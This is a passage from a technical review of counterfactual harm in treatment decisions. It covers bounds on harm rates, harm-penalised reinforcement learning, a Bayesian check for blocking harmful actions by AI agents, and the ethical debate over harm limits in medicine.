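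Scauda and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such tiers to decide which combinations to discontinue, subject to clinical review. A 70% probability is a lenient standard for that decision. The trial changed patients' chances of receiving each drug as results came in, using finer biomarkers than these four subtypes, so the raw response rates may be confounded. They present the analysis as an illustration, not as clinical advice.

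### How often treatment harms, and by how much

If outcomes have more than two values, a limit can apply to how often harm occurs or to how large it is. If higher values are better, the frequency of harm is P(Y(1) < Y(0)), and its expected size is the average of max(0, Y(0) − Y(1)) over everyone. The two are equal for a binary outcome.

In another example from Scauda and colleagues, two treatments have the same worst-case harm rate but differ in how much each harmed person loses. Everyone now receives treatment 0, which gives 30% of people a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0. Treatment 1 gives everyone a score of 1. Treatment 2 gives 60% a score of 2 and the rest 0. Moving everyone to treatment 1 harms exactly 30% of people, who lose one point each. Moving everyone to treatment 2 could harm up to 30%, who would lose two points each.

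The average scores are 0.6, 1 and 1.2, so treatment 2 is the best on average. But if the expected size of harm is limited to 0.3, the best policy moves everyone to treatment 1, for an average of 1. Under the same limit, only half of the population could move to treatment 2, for an average of 0.9. Treatment 1 does better under the limit because it leaves nobody with a score of 0, while treatment 2 leaves some people with that score. Moving people straight to the treatment with the best average is guaranteed to be optimal only if, for every score, that treatment gives at least as many people that score or higher as each alternative does. A binary outcome always meets this condition.

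The largest expected size of harm has a known formula. It occurs when the people who would do best without treatment are the ones who do worst with it. If Qz(u) is the score that a share u of people fall at or below with treatment z, the bound is

∫₀¹ max(0, Q0(1 − u) − Q1(u)) du.

The frequency has a different bound, which we can derive by picking any score y. If someone scores at most y without treatment and at least y with it, treatment doesn't harm them. Everyone whom it harms must therefore score above y without treatment or below y with it, so

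P(Y(1) < Y(0)) ≤ P(Y(0) > y) + P(Y(1) < y).

The best bound uses the y that minimises the right-hand side. For a binary outcome, y = 0 gives μ0 and y = 1 gives 1 − μ1, so the bound is again γ(x). Scauda and colleagues trace sharp bounds on the distribution of treatment effects to work including a 1982 paper by Makarov.

Different pairings produce the two worst cases. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both arms of a trial, and treatment raises the average from 50 to 55.

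| How the outcomes pair up | Share harmed | Expected size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Most people harmed | 80% | Almost 0 |
| Greatest expected size (correlation −1) | 40% | 5.7 points |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0 | 36% | 3.5 points |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.5 | 31% | 2.0 points |
| Jointly normal, correlation 1 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, four fifths of people lose a negligible amount while the rest gain about 25 points each. A limit on the worst-case frequency would therefore block most treatments with a modest average effect because of losses too small to notice. Counting only losses of more than 10 points lowers the bound only to 45%.

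For continuous outcomes, Scauda and colleagues also narrow the range by assuming that a Gaussian copula links the outcomes, as in a joint normal distribution, and by setting a minimum correlation. This assumption excludes some pairings even when the minimum is −1. In the example, it limits the share harmed to 40%, although the trial results are compatible with 80%.

### When some people die before the outcome

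Some outcomes don't exist for people who die. A trial might measure organ function after two days, but a patient who died on the first day has no score. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (Huang and Jiang, 2026) therefore compares outcomes only among "always-survivors", who would live with or without treatment, although we can't tell from the data who these people are.

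They assume monotonicity for survival, so treatment kills nobody who would have lived without it. Suppose 60% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it. Then 60% of patients survive either way (the always-survivors), and treatment saves another 20%. If 70% of treated survivors have a good outcome, 56% of all treated patients do. Anywhere from none to all of the 20% whom treatment saves could have good outcomes. The success rate of always-survivors with treatment is therefore between (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 60% and 0.56/0.60 = 93%. If 75% of untreated survivors do well, we can't tell whether treatment makes always-survivors better or worse off on average.

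This range exists even though Huang and Jiang need only an average, not the share of people harmed. Among policies that save at least as large a share of the people whom treatment could save as a benchmark policy does, they look for the one with the best worst-case improvement over that benchmark. Suppose the benchmark treats everyone with a probability of one half. The worst case for treating someone more often is that treatment does always-survivors as little good as the data allow, and the worst case for treating them less often is that it does as much good as the data allow.

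Each group therefore has two priority scores, one for treating it more than the benchmark does and one for treating it less. Each score is the corresponding change in always-survivors' outcomes divided by the extra survival from treatment. The best policy always treats a group, never treats it, or leaves it at the benchmark, depending on how both scores compare with a common threshold. A group with a score exactly at the threshold may need a lottery.

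Huang and Jiang applied this to mechanical ventilation for 1,429 severely ill sepsis patients, of whom 861 were ventilated. An outcome counted as good if the patient's organ-failure score had not worsened after 48 hours. The learned policy ventilated 54 patients for certain, withheld ventilation from 37 and left the other 1,338 at the benchmark probability of one half. The estimated worst-case improvement among always-survivors was 2.6 percentage points.

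Huang and Jiang acknowledge that monotonicity may fail when a treatment carries real risks. The records also have to include the reasons doctors ventilated some patients and not others.

### Harm at each step of a longer treatment

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for repeated decisions. At each step a person is in some state, described for example by their current test results, and the chosen action affects both the immediate outcome and the next state. The goal is to maximise the total outcome over all steps, usually giving later outcomes less weight.

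*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for harm. Its opening example has four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery for everyone at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. With surgery only at the first step, the total is 29 and the average harm rate falls to a quarter.

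They compare each action with a reference action in the same state. The harm rate is the probability that the action's immediate outcome is worse than the reference action's would have been, and the harm value is the expected size of that loss. An action that does no immediate damage but leads to a worse state later therefore has a harm rate of zero. A treatment that causes a month of side effects counts as harmful even if it prevents years of illness.

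Adding up harm rates over time also doesn't show how the harm is spread across patients. If 5% of patients are worse off at each of 20 visits, they could be the same 5% every time, or every patient could be worse off once. Nor is the discounted sum of harm rates a share of people, since it can be as high as 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

### Estimating the harm, then learning

The method first estimates the harm rate for every recorded state and action, multiplies it by a penalty β, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm, to these penalised outcomes. The algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by repeated regression, where the target is the penalised outcome plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

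To estimate harm, Li, Wu and Shi assume that the recorded state accounts for all confounding and that the potential outcomes follow a known copula. With a Gaussian copula and normal outcomes, the harm rate of action a compared with reference action a′ is

Φ((m′ − m)/s), where s² = v² + v′² − 2ρvv′.

Here m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a in the given state, and m′ and v′ are those under a′. The data supply all four, but not the correlation ρ. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values for ρ. Even ρ = −1 doesn't give the worst case for frequency, as the example with average scores of 50 and 55 showed.

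The learned policy's total penalised outcome provably falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of three errors, which come from estimating harm, estimating long-run values with limited data, and stopping the algorithm after finitely many rounds. The bound grows quickly as the policy looks further ahead. If few states have two almost equally good actions, the learned policy's total harm also approaches that of the best penalised policy. But the proof requires the estimated harm rates to converge to the true ones, which more data won't achieve if ρ or the copula is wrong.

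### Results, and what a penalty does not promise

In a simulation with linear relationships, a penalty of 0.1 reduced average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and the discounted outcome only from 2.30 to 2.26. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, below the 1.55 achieved by choosing actions at random, while average harm stayed at 0.043.

The simulations used the same random noise for both of a person's potential outcomes, so ρ = 1. Under that assumption, an action harms people only in states where it lowers the average immediate outcome. The simulations therefore leave out the hardest case, in which an action helps people in a state on average but harms some of them.

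Li, Wu and Shi also used data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with 60 months of data per patient and four drug combinations. The table gives their estimates for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| No penalty for harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| Penalty of 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| Penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |

A penalty of 5 reduced estimated harm by 70% and the outcome by 16%. However, the reported harm rate of the unpenalised policy is 0.268 at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula makes harm depend on ρ. The results therefore don't show how much a wrong ρ would distort the estimates.

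A penalty doesn't guarantee that harm stays below a limit chosen beforehand. At ρ = 0, a penalty of 5 would meet a 10% limit, but at ρ = 0.5 the same penalty gives a harm rate of 10.9%. Li, Wu and Shi show that a penalised policy is also the best policy under some limit, but that limit is the total harm the policy turns out to cause. A hospital with a fixed limit would have to try different penalties, estimate the harm of each resulting policy and allow for error in those estimates.

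### Agents that learn only from outcomes

Richens and colleagues study the same kind of penalty for AI systems in general. They measure harm relative to a default action, such as leaving a patient untreated, and subtract a multiple of the expected harm from expected utility. Most machine-learning systems instead maximise what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective, the average of a score that depends on the situation, the action and the observed outcome. Human feedback could lower this score for actions that people consider harmful.

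"Counterfactual Harm" defines an action as strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Its main theorem shows that for any factual objective, meaning one that uses no counterfactuals, some distribution shift makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains afterwards. A distribution shift here is a change in how actions lead to outcomes after training. The theorem assumes that the user's preferences depend on outcomes and not only on which action the agent takes.

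For example, two drugs might both raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.8, as treatment does in group A. At first, one drug harms nobody and the other harms 20% of patients. The designers therefore give the agent a lower score for failures on the second drug, and it learns to prescribe the first. Then the shift swaps the drugs' harm rates but leaves all success rates the same. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data look exactly like the old data. The agent keeps prescribing the first drug, even though it now harms 20% of patients and the second harms nobody.

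The proof relies on comparing two such alternatives with the default. An agent that always took the default action would never be strictly harmful, but it would be useless.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the harm-penalised utility never prefers a strictly harmful action, in any environment. But the agent has to know the causal model, including how each person's potential outcomes pair up. With only the data on the two drugs, it couldn't tell which one was harmful either. When the harm is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing it with its upper bound, which for binary outcomes is γ(x). An agent that does this never exceeds its chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but it may still pick the more harmful of the two drugs, because γ is 0.2 for both.

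### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Their application uses a model of how the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, affects the severity of symptoms. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and the default is a dose of zero. A dose of 19.3 mg a day maximises the average effect. With a harm penalty of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, a small improvement in symptoms requires a large increase in harm, so a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average effect.

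Penalising the variance of outcomes also leads to lower doses, and it requires no counterfactuals. But Richens and colleagues show that in a population where outcomes vary a lot among untreated patients and less at higher doses, the variance penalty selects a dose with more harm and less benefit than the dose that maximises the average effect.

The estimated 90% reduction depends on the model's assumption that a patient's random terms would be the same at every dose. This assumption determines how a patient's outcomes at different doses are related, which the trials could not show.

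### The most dangerous plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that could block an AI system's action before it happens. They measure harm as the probability that the action violates a safety specification, without comparing the action with a default. Several hypotheses about the world may fit the evidence but imply different probabilities of harm, so the check takes the highest probability among the plausible hypotheses and blocks the action if it exceeds a threshold.

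For example, suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 4% and 30%, respectively. The average chance is 3.2%. If a hypothesis counts as plausible when its posterior probability is at least 10%, the cautious estimate is 4%. That is a valid bound if either of the first two hypotheses is true, but far too low if the third is.

The pessimistic rule also takes a maximum over every way of pairing the potential outcomes that fits the success rates. It needs accurate success rates and no hidden confounding, but no prior. Bengio and colleagues' check can in principle handle uncertainty about anything its hypotheses describe, including the success rates, but it requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered and to have enough posterior probability to count as plausible.

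Evidence can give the true hypothesis that probability if the hypotheses predict different observations, but hypotheses about counterfactual harm may predict the same ones. Suppose one hypothesis, with a prior probability of 95%, is that treatment harms nobody in group A, and another, with a prior probability of 5%, is that it harms 20% of the group. No trial can shift these probabilities, so with a plausibility cutoff of 10%, the check would always exclude the second hypothesis and put the chance of harm at zero. Including every pairing regardless of its prior probability would give 20%, the worst case that the pessimistic rule uses.

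Checking every action works like setting a separate harm limit within each group, which reduces reward much more than the pessimistic rule's single limit for the whole population does.

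## Should harm that nobody can observe limit decisions at all?

A harm limit usually lowers the average outcome, so some people who would have done well without the limit do badly. The statisticians Dawid and Senn call decisions based on counterfactual harm "dangerously misguided". Defenders of the limit answer that you can't tell from an average whether a decision wrongs anybody. Both sides accept the bounds on the harm rate but disagree about whether it matters what would have happened to a person under the option not chosen.

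### Why harm might deserve its own limit

The case for a limit starts from the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang express this by subtracting more utility for each person harmed than they add for each person helped. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that this asymmetry needs justifying. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would save are both correct decisions, and each saves a life. Valuing them differently requires the view that errors of commission are worse than errors of omission.

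That duty makes a difference because average effects don't reveal harm. Kallus argues that nobody can honestly call a change harmless just because its average effect is zero.

The remaining premise is that whoever introduces a policy is accountable for the people it makes worse off, even without knowing who they are. Scauda and colleagues think it is unrealistic to require that a policy harm nobody, and instead ask the policy maker to do as much good as possible while keeping harm to an acceptable level.

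### Why outcomes might be enough

Dawid and Senn would treat everyone whose features predict a positive average effect. Any other rule that uses the same features produces fewer recoveries, and they find it hard to see how that could be ethical. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug saves 49% of men and harms 21%, so a doctor who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit would refuse it to every man. Survival among men would then fall from 49% to 21%.

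Dawid and Senn also argue that thinking about potential outcomes adds nothing. Suppose a blood test predicts recovery but a patient hasn't had it. The doctor can only average over the possible results, which gives the two overall success rates. Dawid and Senn treat the pair of potential outcomes as a test that nobody can ever run, so averaging over it gives the same two rates. This is correct if only the actual outcome matters, but that assumes the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than letting one die cares about the pair itself, so their average depends on how many people are in each cell of the table.

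They object on philosophical grounds that a patient has two settled potential outcomes only if the future is fully determined. If recovery depends on chance events after treatment, there may be no fact about what would have happened had the patient been treated differently.

Sarvet and Stensrud ask which notion of harm doctors use. On the interventionist definition, a treatment harms a patient if it lowers the expected outcome for people with the same relevant features. They think this definition is closer to medical ethics, which judges doctors who impose risks by a standard of due care. When trials find two treatments equally good on average, a doctor may meet that standard with either one, even though some patients would have done better on the other and so suffer counterfactual harm. If "do no harm" means giving due care, it can't simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm.

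American courts in malpractice cases ask whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions, which seems to support limiting decisions by unobservable harm. But Sarvet and Stensrud note that if liability requires certainty about this, the patient must have been certain to do well without the treatment and badly with it. Success rates of 1 without treatment and 0 with it are enough to express that condition, so the joint distribution of the two outcomes isn't needed.

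Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they warn that a policy maker who counts counterfactual harm will generally accept more deaths for a reason no patient can verify.

### Two drugs with the same survival rate

A good test of these arguments is the case from Mueller and Pearl in which the death rate is 10% with or without the drug. Two hypothetical drugs fit this result: an inert drug that changes nobody's survival, and a swapping drug that saves 10% of patients and kills a different 10%. Both also relieve pain for a while.

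Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to find the inert drug safe. They think the swapping drug would scare away people in mild pain, while people in unbearable pain might risk death for the chance of a cure. But a patient who doesn't know how the swapping drug would affect them has a 10% chance of dying with either drug or with none. Refusing the swapping drug removes a 10% chance that it kills them and adds a 10% chance that they die without it. Someone who cares only about survival and pain should therefore be indifferent between the drugs and prefer either to no drug.

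Better information would make the swapping drug a better choice than the inert one. If researchers found a test that identified the people the swapping drug kills, doctors could give the drug to everyone else and all patients would survive. No test could raise survival above 90% with the inert drug. Mueller and Pearl make a similar point about the men in their main example, where such a test would raise survival from 49% to 70%. So knowing that a drug harms some people is a good reason to look for what distinguishes them, whatever one thinks of harm limits.

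A doctor may still prefer the inert drug, because patients who die on it die of their disease, whereas everyone who dies on the swapping drug would have lived without it. This reason concerns the doctor's responsibility rather than the patient's prospects, and only a reason of this kind can justify a harm limit.

### Russian roulette and snakebites

Basing decisions on responsibility for harm can also lead to absurd advice. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who must fire one of two revolvers, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two revolvers' outcomes are independent, switching to the safer one saves 6 players in 42 and kills 5 in 42 who would otherwise have lived. A rule that counts a harm twice as heavily as a benefit therefore recommends the deadlier revolver.

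The pessimistic rule has a milder form of the same problem. In the worst case, everyone the safer revolver kills would have survived the other one, so the harm rate is 1/7. Under a 10% limit, only 70% of players could switch.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to calculate each player's chance of survival with each revolver before asking whether the switch harms them. Everyone's chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so the switch harms nobody.

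They contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population. A new one fails in people with an unrelated condition, who make up a seventh. The numbers are the same as before, but switching now moves the risk of death from some particular people to others, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think reluctance to switch can be reasonable. Losses that are fixed in advance can still reasonably be treated as random in some cases. Suppose a company would lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The company could reasonably treat these losses as random because the numbers mark no relevant difference between people.

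A patient's outcome usually depends on both stable traits and luck, and a trial's two success rates don't show how much each contributes. A harm limit is easier to defend when biology suggests that treatment is dangerous for a particular kind of patient, as with the severe and mild forms of disease in group A, than when deaths are mostly bad luck.

### The axiom in dispute

Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that weighing harm in this way violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that it doesn't have to. The axioms require that a person can compare any two options, that their preferences don't run in a circle, that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them, and that small changes in probability have no abrupt effect.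 Preferences that weigh harm meet all four conditions if an option's description includes everyone's potential outcomes as well as what actually happens.

The two sides disagree about a fifth axiom. It requires indifference between two situations if the decision, the people's features and the distribution of actual outcomes are the same in both, whatever would have happened under other decisions. Anyone who accepts all five axioms must judge policies only by actual outcomes, the decisions taken and recorded features. They must also be indifferent between giving the inert drug and the swapping drug, since 90% of patients survive with each.

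The theorem shows that caring about harm is coherent, but not that anyone should care about it. It also supports only giving harm some weight in decisions, not setting a hard limit on it.

Koch and colleagues give an example in which the roulette numbers seem less absurd. One sixth of arrestees commit a new crime if a judge releases them before trial, and one seventh do if the judge demands cash bail, which may mean jail. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new crime for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge might prefer release because the state should be slow to coerce people. But jail is a burden on everyone it holds, including those who would never have reoffended. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a judge imposes bail accounts for that burden without counterfactuals, so the example gives only weak support for counting counterfactual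 harm.

The criticism of averaging first is stronger, because several formulas can express the same weight on harm and agree when outcomes are 0 or 1, but give opposite recommendations when probabilities replace those outcomes.

### What a patient's own choice adds

Mueller and Pearl claimed that only a counterfactual analysis would show that the drug in their main example kills men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey of patients' choices. With the survey, an ordinary average effect also shows the danger, since the drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among men who would avoid it.

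They prove that this agreement is general: with or without a survey, the two analyses detect harm in exactly the same cases.

If a doctor could ask each man what he would choose and follow the answer, 70% of the men would survive and nobody would be harmed compared with no treatment. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor should use a patient's answer when it is available. But they doubt that answers from one setting apply in another. In the TARGET arthritis trial, for example, patients in two sub-studies with nearly identical designs differed in important ways even before treatment.

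The theorem is about proving that harm exists, so it doesn't settle whether to have a harm limit. In the three-group example, neither analysis detects harm, but the pessimistic rule still withholds treatment because the data can't rule harm out.

### Using harm to decide who goes first

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) notes that this debate is entirely about harm to a single individual. Scauda and colleagues agree that it is very hard to say whether a man should get Mueller and Pearl's drug. They then ask who a policy maker should give it to first if there isn't enough for everyone, and their answer, as before, is women.

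Harm only breaks ties here between patients with equal average gains, so considering it does not reduce the number of recoveries. Dawid and Senn would rank patients by average effect, so they have no reason to object or to put women first. A man might object, since the drug improves his chances as much as a woman's. Without the survey, the worst-case harm rate is the same for both sexes, so the pessimistic rule would rank them about equally.

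When average gains differ between groups, ranking the groups by harm leads to fewer recoveries. In the three-group example, with enough doses for 70% of the population, ranking by average effect means treating groups A and B, for a gain of 0.18. Ranking by average effect per unit of worst-case harm means treating A and C, for a gain of 0.135, which is 450 fewer recoveries in a population of 10,000.

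### Who loses treatment under a limit

Even when there are enough doses for everyone, a harm-rate limit can deny people a treatment that helps them on average. Under a 10% limit, the pessimistic rule leaves out most of group B, the group that does worst without treatment. In a population of 10,000, 2,833 people go without a treatment that each would have reason to want, since it would raise their chance of a good outcome from 30% to 50%.

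Scauda and colleagues want to protect people whom a change would make worse off. They see this as a separate question of justice from protecting the worst-off, which they don't claim to do. A supporter of the limit can add that some gains don't justify harming other people. That position is coherent, but here the limit protects and denies treatment to the same 2,833 people, and nobody can tell in advance which of them treatment would harm. A health service could let informed patients in group B opt in, but it would then have to decide whether their consent removes the objection to harming them or whether they still count towards the limit.

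A further objection is that the harm may not exist. The trial is compatible with anything between these two cases for the 2,833 people:

| | Treatment would help | Treatment would harm | Net gain from treating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 567 | 0 | 567 |
| Most harm | 1,417 | 850 | 567 |

Applying the limit loses 567 good outcomes for certain and prevents between 0 and 850 harms. One defence of the limit is that whoever proposes a change should have to show that it is safe, but a larger trial with the same features could never show this for group B, even if treatment harmed nobody in that group. Someone who finds it plausible that outcomes with and without treatment have a non-negative correlation has good reason to use the harm bound based on that assumption. Under that bound, the 10% limit allows treatment for everyone.

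Sarvet and Stensrud object that nobody can check a counterfactual policy by direct observation. This objection applies to the true harm rate but not to the worst-case rate, which a trial can measure. A regulator can therefore enforce a limit on the worst-case rate, but can't find out how much harm the limit prevented.

### When the baseline moves

The choice of baseline can change whether a rule meets a harm limit. If everyone in the three-group example already gets the treatment, adopting the pessimistic rule would mean withdrawing it from those 2,833 people. This would harm at least 5.7% of the population and possibly 14.2%, so a rule chosen to respect a 10% limit might break it.

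With more than two treatments and graded outcomes, comparisons can even run in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud construct an example with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Possible results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent disease |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop disease resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

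In one example, the outcomes from worst to best are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent disease, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps at least as many people as it harms, and so does moving from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of people worse off than no treatment. Expected utility can't produce such a cycle, because it gives each treatment a single score.

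Using the same baseline for all comparisons removes the circle. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of people and weak ones harm at least two thirds. A regulator who instead updates the baseline after each approval also loses track of the total harm, because two successive changes that each harm 5% of people can leave 10% worse off than they were at the start. A fixed baseline avoids both problems, but someone still has to justify it, and "no treatment" becomes an odd choice once a good treatment has been standard for years.

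### Limits on things that can be observed

A decision maker could avoid counterfactuals by limiting something that a trial records, such as bad outcomes among treated people, which Ek and Zachariah cap. This cap can't distinguish the inert drug from the swapping drug, since 10% of patients die on each. A 20% cap would also forbid a drug that cuts deaths from 95% to 50%.

Another option is to limit recorded side effects. Yan and colleagues cite KEYNOTE-189, a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients on pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy had severe adverse events, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. A limit on the increase would count this as 1.4 percentage points of harm. Such a limit protects patients from toxicity, but it misses anyone whose cancer the drug made worse. The increase is also a net figure, like an average effect on survival, so the share of patients who had a severe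 event only because of the drug could be anything from 1.4% to 34.2%.

A ban on treating any recorded group that treatment makes worse off on average would prevent interventionist harm. But a policy that maximises reward already obeys this ban, so adding it would not further protect people who are harmed by treatment in a group that benefits on average.

Yan and colleagues' own method instead addresses how a treatment causes harm, which they split into direct and indirect paths. A cancer drug harms a patient directly if it would leave them worse off even if toxicity stayed at the level it would have been without the drug. It harms them indirectly if, given that they take the drug, the change in toxicity makes them worse off.

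The harm rates for the direct and indirect paths don't add up to the total harm rate. In one example, a drug changes nobody's final outcome. The drug directly harms half of the population and directly helps the other half, but the indirect path cancels both effects. The total harm rate is zero, while the rate for each path is 50%. Blocking the indirect path would harm the first half and help the second.

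This makes path-specific harm useful as a diagnostic. If most of the harm comes from toxicity, a lower dose or better supportive care might prevent it without denying anyone treatment. But the data again give only a range for the harm through each path. Calculating that range also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both toxicity and the final outcome, which randomising the drug doesn't guarantee.
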